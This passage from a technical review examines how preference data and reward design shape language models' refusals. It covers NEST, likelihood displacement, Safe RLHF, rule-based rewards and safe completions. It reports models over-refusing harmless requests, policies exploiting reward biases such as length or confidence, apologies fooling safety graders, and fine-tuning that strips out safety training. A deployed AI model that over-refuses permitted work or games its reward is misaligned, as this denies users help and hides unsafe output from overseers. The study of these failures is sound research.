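The model lost much of its safety training in every case, but least when trained on the specific explanations. The same was true when the further training used school mathematics problems. The share of harmful requests refused fell from 60.6% to 16.2% for the model trained on fixed refusals, and from 67.7% to 34.2% for the one trained on explanations.

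Training on explanations didn't reduce over-refusal in this setup. The model refused 9.6% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, compared with 9.2% after training on fixed refusals. Kim and Kim got a large improvement by training on reasons alone, and the results may differ because the two studies used different mixtures of data. The explanations also contained highly specific harmful detail slightly more often (5.2% against 4.0%), so developers should still check them for it.

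### Choosing among the model's own responses

Zhang and colleagues used these findings to design NEST, a method that has a version for DPO. For each prompt, the model writes 50 responses. One scoring model gives each response a helpfulness score $r$, and another gives it a harm score $c$, which is negative for safe responses. The chosen response is the safe one with the lowest product $r \times c$.

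Suppose three safe responses have these invented scores.

| Safe response | $r$ | $c$ | $r \times c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | −1 | −5 | 5 |
| Refusal with a reason and an alternative | 2 | −3 | −6 |
| Detailed answer close to the safety limit | 4 | −0.5 | −2 |

The method picks the second response, which is both helpful and clearly safe. The bare refusal has the best harm score but ranks last because its two scores are both negative, which makes their product positive.

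If any of the 50 responses are harmful, NEST uses the most harmful one as the rejected response. If none are, it rejects an unhelpful response that is close to the safety limit. If every response is both safe and helpful, it rejects the one that is weakest on safety and helpfulness combined. Some pairs therefore compare a good safe response with a bad safe one. Based on the calculations with the toy reward, these comparisons seem valuable.

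The researchers compared NEST with the original PKU-SafeRLHF pairs on three models, again measuring the share of harmful responses on AdvBench.

| Model | Pairs | After DPO | After further training on harmless data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Original | 0.1% | 75.4% |
| | NEST | 0.2% | 71.3% |
| Alpaca-7B | Original | 66.3% | 86.8% |
| | NEST | 58.1% | 84.4% |
| Vicuna-7B | Original | 7.6% | 48.5% |
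| | NEST | 3.5% | 45.8% |

NEST's advantage after further training was only 2 to 4 points. Mistral's rate of harmful responses rose from almost zero to more than 70% with either set of pairs, so even models trained on better pairs need to be tested for safety again after every round of training.

Another experiment on Alpaca-7B kept the pool of safe candidates fixed and changed only the rule for choosing among them. After further training, 60.8% of responses were harmful with NEST's rule and 61.0% with a random safe response. Choosing the safe response with the lowest perplexity gave 58.6%, and choosing the highest gave 65.8%. For lasting safety, NEST's rule seems to matter less than using safe responses with low perplexity. The rule might still produce more helpful refusals, but this experiment didn't measure helpfulness.

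Relying on the model's own responses also leaves some prompts without an acceptable response. Alpaca produced none for 34.4% of prompts, and the other two models produced none for about 11.5%. NEST skips those prompts, although the model probably needs good examples most on them. Zhang and colleagues suggest sampling more responses or adding outside responses after checking them.

Other work on DPO cautions against using only on-policy responses. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025) finds that the best source of responses depends on how far training has progressed. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) warns that overusing on-policy responses can make training unstable.

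### When the two responses are too alike

DPO's loss falls as the difference between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses grows, so it can improve while both responses become less likely. Suppose a model gives each response a probability of 20%, and training lowers these to 10% for the chosen response and 1% for the rejected one. The chosen response is now ten times as likely as the rejected one, but 29 percentage points of probability have moved to other responses, and the loss doesn't determine which ones.

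Preference training can make the preferred response less likely, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. In their simplest experiment, they trained small models on one prompt to prefer "No" to "Never". For OLMo-1B, the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, and "Yes" became more likely.

This happens because the training step pushes the model's output along the difference between the vectors that represent "No" and "Never". Both words express a negative answer, so much of what their vectors share cancels out, and what remains may point toward "Yes".

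Two refusals can have the same problem. Razin and colleagues had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each write two responses per harmful prompt. They preferred refusals to other responses and used a reward model to break ties. Both models already refused most requests, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. DPO reduced Gemma's refusal rate from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, even though the training was meant only to increase refusals.

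The researchers derived a score for predicting which pairs cause displacement. With $h^+_k$ and $h^-_j$ for the model's internal vectors at each token of the chosen and rejected responses, the score is

$$\text{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_k h^+_k,\ \sum_j h^-_j \Big\rangle - \Big\lVert \sum_k h^+_k \Big\rVert^2$$

A higher score means the model represents the two responses more similarly, relative to the chosen response's similarity to itself. On UltraFeedback, the probability of the chosen responses fell more in groups of pairs with higher scores. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, didn't predict displacement. Two responses can therefore share much of their wording without causing displacement.

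The score also depends on length. If every pair of internal vectors had the same positive inner product, the score would be proportional to $L^+(L^- - L^+)$, where $L^+$ and $L^-$ are the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses. It would be zero for equal lengths and positive when the rejected response is longer. This rough calculation suggests that a short refusal paired with a long harmful answer may also lose probability, even though the two have opposite meanings.

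Razin and colleagues filtered their data using a length-adjusted version of the score. Pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer usually scored lower than pairs with two responses of the same kind. Training on the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores raised refusal rates instead of reducing them. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more brought back the drop in refusals. Adding a term to the loss that directly rewards the chosen response also prevented the drop, though it increased refusals less.

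Human-labeled responses from a varied set of models didn't cause displacement either, which supports the view that mixing responses from different models is acceptable if the labels are right.

Training on a model's own responses worked well in *More is Less* but badly for Razin and colleagues, likely because the models in *More is Less* didn't yet refuse consistently and a reward model picked the best and worst of several responses. The two responses in each of those pairs therefore probably differed in safety, whereas most of Razin and colleagues' pairs contained two equally safe responses.

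Displacement also appears with ordinary safety data. Cherednichenko and Klypa trained models from several families on PKU-SafeRLHF. On Gemma-2, where they measured the change in likelihood, both DPO and SafeDPO made the chosen responses much less likely. Across the models, both methods improved safety but increased over-refusal and lowered answer quality. A new loss that pulls each response's probability back toward its starting value made models nearly as safe as DPO did, with less over-refusal and better answers. This loss also differs from DPO in other ways, so the result doesn't prove that displacement caused the over-refusal.

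Under DPO, training on comparisons between good and bad refusals can make refusals less likely overall. A reward model avoids this problem because raising one response's score doesn't take probability from another. A developer who uses DPO can add a term that rewards the chosen response, and monitor both that response's probability and the refusal rate during training.

### Editing one response to make the other

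Another way to control a pair is to edit one response to produce the other. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, using a method they call CLAIR. They asked GPT-4 Turbo to improve a response from Llama-3-8B-Instruct with as few changes as possible, then used the edited version as the chosen response and the original as the rejected one.

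For comparison, the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write a new answer from scratch. Both kinds of pair have the same rejected response and a chosen response from a strong model, but the edited pairs have fewer irrelevant differences between the two responses. The table gives the average change in accuracy on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers.

| Chosen response | Training method | June 2024 version | August 2024 version |
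|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal edit | DPO | −1.7 points | +2.8 points |
| Minimal edit | APO-zero | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| New answer from GPT-4 Turbo | DPO | −6.9 points | −4.4 points |
| New answer from GPT-4 Turbo | APO-zero | −2.7 points | −12.0 points |
| Better of two from Llama itself | DPO | +0.6 points | +2.7 points |

Training the model simply to imitate the new answers raised its accuracy by 0.5 and 2.7 points, so the answers themselves weren't bad. Contrasting them with the model's own answers caused the harm, as in *More is Less*, though here the harm was to general ability.

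Minimal edits had a clear advantage only with APO-zero, whose loss is

$$-\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)\big) + \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l)\big)$$

This loss explicitly raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, while DPO controls only the difference between them. With plain DPO, minimal edits did no better overall than choosing between two of Llama's own answers. Displacement may be part of the reason, since the two responses in an edited pair are similar by design.

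None of these tests measured safety. Making a harmful answer safe takes more than a minimal edit, because replacing the harmful instructions with a reason for refusing and an alternative changes most of the text. The editor can still keep the tone, layout and approximate length, so that differences in these features don't reveal which response is labeled safe.

### How large the quality difference should be

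Preference training can work even when the chosen response isn't excellent. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, proposed that a model can learn from the difference between two weak responses, even if it can already write a better one itself. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu model to prefer responses from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to those from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Its average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on a dataset built with much stronger models gave an average of 63.0.

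They then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, always choosing the larger model's response. Results improved as the average quality difference grew to about 0.55 points on a 5-point scale, but larger differences usually brought no further benefit. Two pairings with a positive difference made the model worse, which the researchers tentatively link to displacement.

In a simpler experiment, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct went from 5.9 bold section headings per response to 81.1 after DPO on pairs in which a response with three headings was preferred to one with two. The model learned to use more headings, and it used far more than any training example had. If the safe response in safety data is always the shorter and vaguer one, a model might similarly become more curt than the refusals it trained on.

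The more capable model in a pairing can also be the less safe one. The larger Qwen model was more capable than the smaller one but gave harmful answers to disguised requests (jailbreaks) more often. Training on that pairing reduced the Tülu model's average score for resisting jailbreaks from 90.1 to 74.7. Geng and colleagues suspect that the model learned this weakness from the pairs. But a similar pairing of Llama models reduced the score to 82.0, even though the larger Llama was more resistant than the smaller one, so the prompts that both pairings shared probably account for part of the drop.

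Later tests on reasoning tasks give the hypothesis mixed support. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Using stronger writers for the chosen answers barely changed the model's results in mathematics but steadily improved them in science and coding. Its mathematics accuracy rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0% across all four combinations of right and wrong answers, even when the chosen answer was wrong and the rejected one was right. A better benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that the labels are correct.

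*From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) checked labels based on model size against known answers. When exactly one response in a reasoning pair was right, the label was correct only about two-thirds of the time. One of the pairings also made a stronger model slightly worse. Labels based on a writer's general ability are too noisy for safety data, where a reversed label can teach a model to prefer harmful responses.

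### Rewriting the wifi pair

In the wifi pair from the beginning, the one-line refusal needs the most work. A better version might read:

> Getting into your neighbor's network without permission is illegal in most places, so I won't explain how to do it. If your own internet is down, you could ask your neighbor for a guest password or connect through your phone. If the router is yours, holding its reset button usually restores the password printed on the label.

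This response names the act, gives a reason and solves two problems the user might have. It also avoids a stock opening, and other refusals in the dataset should begin in different ways. The model being trained could be instructed to explain the refusal and offer alternatives, and it could write several drafts for a person or a tested grader to choose from. If none of the safe drafts is good enough, an outside writer can edit one.

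The harmful response should come from the same model if possible, and someone should confirm that it is harmful. The developer can match the new refusal's length and layout by shortening the existing answer to about 60 words with no bullet points, without adding harmful detail.

One matched pair can't teach everything, so the rewritten refusal works best in a small family of pairs.

| Preferred response | Other response | Purpose |
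|---|---|---|
| New refusal | Harmful answer of similar length and style | Teach safety without a quality gap |
| New refusal | "I can't help with that." | Teach that better refusals are better |
| Short, plain refusal with a reason | Original polished harmful answer | Teach that safety outweighs polish |
| Either one, at random | The same refusal with an added apology | Remove the value of the apology |
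| Instructions for recovering one's own wifi password | A refusal | Prevent over-refusal |

The third row keeps some lopsided pairs, and the fourth is a tie. The second row is the riskiest under DPO, for the reasons above, and may be better suited to training a reward model.

The toy reward gives a rough idea of the combined effect of the first three rows. If they appear in equal numbers, with a quality difference of one unit in the second and third rows, the weights are $a = 2.51$ for safety and $b = 0.97$ for quality. Better writing raises the score, but a harmful answer must be about 2.6 units higher in quality to beat a safe one, compared with 1 unit without the third row.

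None of these studies tested this exact family of pairs, so the developer would have to find its proportions by experiment. Before training, the developer can run the word-based classifier from the audit on the matched pairs and rewrite the pairs again if the classifier relies on a writer's favorite phrases.

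## Scoring safety and quality separately

A repaired preference pair still has a single label that combines judgments of safety and quality. Developers can instead score the two separately and combine the scores only when they calculate the reward. A curt refusal then gets full credit for safety and little for quality. How well this works depends on what each score actually measures and how the developer combines them.

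### A reward model and a cost model

For *Safe RLHF*, annotators gave each response a safety label and ranked helpfulness and harmlessness separately, as in the same group's PKU-SafeRLHF. This makes it possible to see where the two rankings conflict.

The researchers trained an ordinary reward model $R$ on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model $C$ on the harmlessness rankings, with a higher cost for a more harmful response. A Bradley-Terry score has no natural zero, because the loss uses only differences. They therefore added the safety labels to the cost model's loss:

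$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_1)-C(y_2)\big)-\log\sigma\big(t_1C(y_1)\big)-\log\sigma\big(t_2C(y_2)\big)$$

Here $y_1$ is the more harmful response, and $t$ is $+1$ for a response labeled unsafe and $-1$ for one labeled safe. The last two terms push the scores of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it.

The language model then has to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average cost under a limit:

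$$\text{maximize } E[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E[C] + d \le 0$$

The developer chooses the safety margin $d$. Training alternates between adjusting the language model to increase $R - \lambda C$ and updating the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which is the current weight on harm. The update raises $\lambda$ if the average $C$ is over the limit and lowers it if not.

Suppose the model can give three replies to the wifi request, with these invented scores.

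| Reply | $R$ | $C$ | $R-\lambda C$ at $\lambda=0$ | At $\lambda=1$ | At $\lambda=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-line refusal | −1 | −3 | −1 | 2 | **14** |
| Refusal with a reason and alternatives | 2 | −2 | 2 | **4** | 12 |
| Fluent instructions | 4 | 3 | **4** | 1 | −11 |

The instructions score highest when $\lambda$ is below 0.4, because the weight on safety is then too low for their harm to outweigh their fluency. The better refusal scores highest only when $\lambda$ is between 0.4 and 3. Above 3, the weight is so high that the curt one-line refusal scores highest, because this cost model rates it as slightly safer.

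Someone still has to choose $d$ when $\lambda$ is adjusted automatically, because the limit applies to the average cost. With $d=0$ and only this prompt, the best solution is to give the instructions 40% of the time and the better refusal 60% of the time, since $0.4 \times 3 - 0.6 \times 2 = 0$. Setting $d=2$ rules out the instructions, but at $d=2.5$ the model has to give the one-line refusal half the time. The researchers would have preferred a limit on every response, but they considered this too hard to enforce with reinforcement learning.

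After three rounds of training Alpaca-7B with the method, the share of harmful responses on the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human evaluators also found the final model more helpful than the original. Each round added new data, and the later rounds added prompts that had exposed weaknesses, so these improvements can't be attributed entirely to the objective.

Two comparisons better isolate the effect of the design. The first used annotators' overall preferences for training, which improved helpfulness but improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did. Annotators agreed with each other 61.7% of the time when giving one overall preference for the first round's responses, compared with 69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety when they judged these separately. The second comparison replaced the adjustable $\lambda$ with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. In GPT-4's judgment,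 the extreme weights improved one goal at the expense of the other, and even the moderate ones (1 and 2) did worse than Safe RLHF.

### Llama 2's two reward models

Meta had used two reward models a few months earlier, because it expected a single model to struggle with both goals. *Llama 2* combines the safety score $R_s$ and the helpfulness score $R_h$ with a switch:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt is tagged as risky or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

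On Meta's safety test set, the 0.15 threshold caught 55% of unsafe responses, and 89% of the responses below it were unsafe.

On a risky prompt, the helpfulness score has no effect, so the safety model alone determines which of two refusals scores higher. But the safety model measured helpfulness poorly. On general pairs where annotators had found one response significantly more helpful, it agreed with them 64.6% of the time, compared with 80.7% for the helpfulness model. Meta mixed 10% helpfulness data into the safety model's training and found that this particularly improved its accuracy on pairs where both responses were safe. Training the toy reward out of its preference for curt refusals required the same kind of pair.

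### Scoring the features of a refusal

OpenAI split the safety judgment into smaller parts. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe a method that asks a language model yes-or-no questions about each response. Does it apologize? Does it state that it can't comply? Does it criticize the user? Does it provide what the user asked for? The total reward is

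$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

where $\phi_i$ is mainly the grader's probability that the answer to question $i$ is yes, and $R_{\text{helpful}}$ comes from a reward model that learned only from harmless requests. Some features combine several answers into a class, such as "ideal".

The developer writes rules that rank combinations of answers. For a request the model should refuse, a polite refusal ranks above a scolding one, and both rank above compliance. A small program then finds weights that put synthetic responses in this order, with a loss for any pair in which the better response scores less than 1 point above the other.

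Suppose the helpfulness model gives a polite refusal 0.5, a scolding refusal 0.7 and the wifi instructions 2. The rules must then score the polite refusal at least 1.2 points above the scolding one and at least 2.5 above the instructions. In the experiments, the helpfulness model gave good refusals, bad refusals and harmful content nearly the same scores, so the rules had to determine almost the whole ranking.

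Mu and colleagues compared three large models trained with reinforcement learning. Researchers who didn't know which model had written each response judged the results.

| Source of the safety signal | Responses without disallowed content | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness data only) | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human comparisons | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The model trained with rules avoided most of the over-refusal but produced slightly more harmful content. On 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, an automatic grader found disallowed content in 4.0% of its responses, compared with 0.2% for the model trained on human comparisons.

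The model trained on human comparisons was a second attempt. The first refused every harmless request in the test set, although safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data. Only a third of the harmless prompts were paired with a rejected refusal, so the data contained three times as many preferred refusals as rejected ones. The team fixed this by adding rejected refusals to the harmless prompts. The reweighting experiment on the Skywork data had the same problem because it reduced the weight of pairs with rejected refusals.

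These rules weren't designed to close the quality gap. For most disallowed requests, the ideal response was little more than a brief apology and a statement of inability. Only self-harm prompts called for a more personal reply. Kim and Kim found that stock openings increase over-refusal in models trained by imitation, but this model rarely over-refused. A likely reason is that the rules directly penalized refusals of harmless requests.

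Rules let a developer see such a choice and change it. Human annotators sometimes follow preferences that nobody wrote down. In one experiment, some annotators favored replies to self-harm prompts that gave a US hotline number, which wouldn't have helped users elsewhere. But rules need a capable grader. The smallest grader answered the questions correctly 44% of the time and the largest 94%, and over-refusal fell with larger graders.

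### Rewarding the most helpful safe answer

Safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, changes what counts as a good refusal. Yuan and colleagues explain that earlier models learned to comply or refuse based on the user's apparent intent. In their example, o3 gave full electrical details for igniting a firework charge from a distance when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused a blunter request for the same information.

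The new method scores the response:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

Both scores run from 0 to 1. The safety score $s$ is 1 for a response within policy, 0 for a severe violation and something in between for a minor one. The helpfulness score $h$ can be high if a response does what the user asked, or if it helps indirectly with a well-reasoned refusal and useful alternatives.

Here are invented scores for the wifi replies, with a fourth reply that gives some hints.

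| Reply | $h$ | $s$ | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-line refusal | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with a reason and alternatives | 0.70 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Hints that slightly violate the policy | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.76 |
| Fluent instructions | 1.00 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

When $s=1$, the reward equals $h$, so the more helpful of two safe responses always scores higher. When $s=0$, better writing doesn't raise the reward. The formula matches the intended rule at these extremes. For values of $s$ in between, helpfulness can still make up for a small violation, as the third row shows.

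Before this stage, the model learns by imitation to choose between a direct answer, a partial answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal with alternatives. The policy also changed to focus on whether a response would make a harmful act materially easier, although the model should still refuse a user who states a clear intent to cause harm. Participants in Zheng and colleagues' study preferred partial answers to refusals, but those partial answers did not disclose what they left out. GPT-5's reply to the firework question states what it leaves out.

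Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many ways. People rated responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| Model | Responses rated safe | Judged more helpful than its counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled: safe completions | 90% | 53% |
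| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

Automatic graders scored responses to about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. In the controlled comparison, safe completions were safer on dual-use prompts, whose intent is unclear, and about as safe on the rest, except for a small drop in safety on openly malicious requests about illicit acts. GPT-5 Thinking was 9 percentage points safer than o3 on dual-use prompts and 10 points safer on malicious ones.

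On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models in the controlled comparison were equally safe on these prompts, but the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a 4-point scale.

The largest gain in helpfulness, more than 1 point, came on malicious prompts. Part of this gain follows from the scale, which gives a bare refusal 1 point, safety advice 2 and useful alternatives 3, so a model that stops writing bare refusals is bound to score higher. The human ratings are better evidence that people find the new responses more useful.

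The controlled comparison changed both the imitation examples and the reward, so it can't show how much the product formula contributed. But it is the closest large-scale test of whether developers can train a model to write better safe responses without making it less safe, and the result is encouraging.

### Later practice at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI seems to have kept the approach. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the safety measures for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as for GPT-5. In its safety overview for the model GPT-6 Astra (2026), OpenAI reports improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol both in safely completing unsafe requests and in avoiding needless refusals. This suggests that safe completion is still a goal, but it doesn't show whether training still multiplies the two scores.

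Refusals remain important for some risks. In another account of Astra's development, OpenAI describes combining trained refusals with classifiers and after-the-fact monitoring. When OpenAI tested attempts to bypass the cybersecurity safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Yuan and colleagues cite Anthropic's February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reports a preference for responses that both follow policy and are more helpful. They note that this balances the same considerations without an explicit formula. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now several generations old, so its card is weak evidence about how Anthropic trains current models.

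Researchers have also tried to improve refusals without retraining the model. *ALTSTEER* (2026) aims to steer refusals toward an explanation and constructive alternatives without changing when the model refuses.

### Errors that separate scores leave in place

A helpfulness score can still be low for every refusal, as in the serial-killer example from Safe RLHF. If $h$ measured only compliance, the two refusals in the safe-completion table might both get 0.1. The reward would then not favor the better refusal, and the hints would easily score higher than both. This is why indirect helpfulness matters so much in Yuan and colleagues' design. The audit's check on graders, which scores the best available refusals for quality, can also be used here.

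The safety score has the opposite weakness. Separate labels keep opinions about writing out of the safety judgment, but the cost model still takes the whole response as input. If most of the safe responses in its training data are curt, it can lower its loss by treating curtness as a sign of safety, just as the toy reward did. *Safe RLHF* reported that its cost models classified 85% to 96% of responses correctly on its own test data, but the one tested in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* marked most of the safe examples as unsafe. With errors like that, the model could score even a thoughtful refusal above the cost limit, and $\lambda$ would keep rising until only the most stereotyped refusals scored well.

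Stock phrases can also hide harm, as Feng and colleagues found with guard models. If an apology caused the safety grader in $r=h\cdot s$ to score full harmful instructions as safe, the response could get $h=1$ and $s=1$, the highest possible reward. Reinforcement learning would then strengthen this behavior whenever the model produced it. The added-apology test suggested for reward models and judges can catch this before training.

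The product has no explicit weight, but the scales chosen for the two scores act as a weight. If the developer used $s^2$ in place of $s$, the slightly unsafe hints would score $0.95 \times 0.8^2 \approx 0.61$, below the good refusal's 0.70, even though the responses were the same. Mu and colleagues saw a similar effect when they set the weights of their rules by hand. The hand-set weights generally led to more over-refusal than the fitted ones, though they could also make the model safer.

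### Removing one bias and strengthening another

Correcting a score for a known bias may lead the model to exploit a different one. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a strong reward model and subtracted a penalty for length:

$$\tilde R = R - \lambda\,\frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}$$

They ran the training four times at each of three penalty strengths.

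| | No penalty ($\lambda=0$) | Strongest penalty ($\lambda=8$) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

With the length penalty, responses became shorter, as intended, but also more confident and less accurate on trivia questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes. The researchers think training had shifted from exploiting length to exploiting confidence. Some of the lost accuracy might also come directly from having less room to answer.

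They also proved that no score calculated on a fixed test set can reliably show whether a correction removed a bias, moved it or went too far, even if the test set includes the true quality of every response. In the proof, they construct cases that have the same reward model, correction and test data, and differ only in the language model that training starts from. The correction gets the same score in each case but has different effects on the trained models. RM-Bench and RewardBench are fixed tests of this kind.

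One published correction for length reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across all the responses in a test set. Within individual prompts, however, four of the five corrected reward models gave shorter responses higher rewards. The within-prompt result matters more because training compares responses to the same prompt.

To detect such changes, a developer has to train, or at least select responses, with both the original and the corrected reward, then compare the results on true quality and on other features that might have changed. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods and found that none reported all the evidence needed.

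Their experiments don't involve refusals, but similar problems could plausibly arise in safety training. Penalizing curt refusals might produce long, empty ones, and rewarding refusals that offer alternatives might produce irrelevant suggestions. After Anthropic reduced evasiveness in 2022, overtrained models began adding stock phrases of reassurance. A developer who changes how refusals are scored should therefore sample from the trained model, check length, apologies, warnings and over-refusal together, and have people judge whether the alternatives are useful.

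### Recovering safety from raters with different tastes

Most preference data has no separate safety labels. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, propose recovering safety from what raters with different goals have in common. For a single response $y$ to prompt $x$, their assumption is that rater $z$ has the reward

$$r(x,y,z) = r_{\text{user}}(x,y,z) + r_{\text{share}}(x,y)$$

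where the shared part is $-K$ for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one. If personal tastes contribute between −3 and 3 points, any penalty above 6 makes every rater prefer every safe response to every unsafe one. Lin and Brown proved that an ordinary reward model will then learn the same ordering, given unlimited data.

But the reward model also learns the majority's preferences. With ten possible responses, a group that supplies more than 90% of the data determines the whole ranking, and a smaller majority can be enough. Adding this reward to the reward for a new task therefore brings in unwanted preferences, and the result depends heavily on the relative weight of the two rewards.

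One solution is to infer the types of rater and learn a separate behavior for each. For a new task, the system chooses among these behaviors using only the task's reward. Each behavior avoids what all the raters consider unsafe, so switching between them should also be safe.

In six simulated control tasks, such as steering a robot within speed limits, the two versions of the method cut safety violations by 97% and 98% compared with optimizing for the task alone. They earned 92% to 93% as much task reward as a method given the true safety rule. A baseline modeled on Safe RLHF, which used separate safety preferences, did slightly better on both measures, so collecting separate labels still seems preferable when a developer can afford it.

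The language test was much simpler, with one query and three categories of response, and the system only chose between two given responses. The method made no unsafe choices and had a task reward of 0.75. Optimizing the task alone gave a higher task reward of 0.95, but an average safety cost of 0.24.

The weak point for the quality gap is the assumption that safety is what raters share. People with different goals may all like fluent writing and dislike refusals. Chatbot Arena voters penalized ethical refusals even on prompts flagged as harmful, which also casts doubt on the idea that a large safety penalty outweighs everything else. A developer could test what raters share by showing them pairs of equally safe responses that differ in fluency. If every group prefers the more fluent response, the shared reward will include fluency as well as safety.
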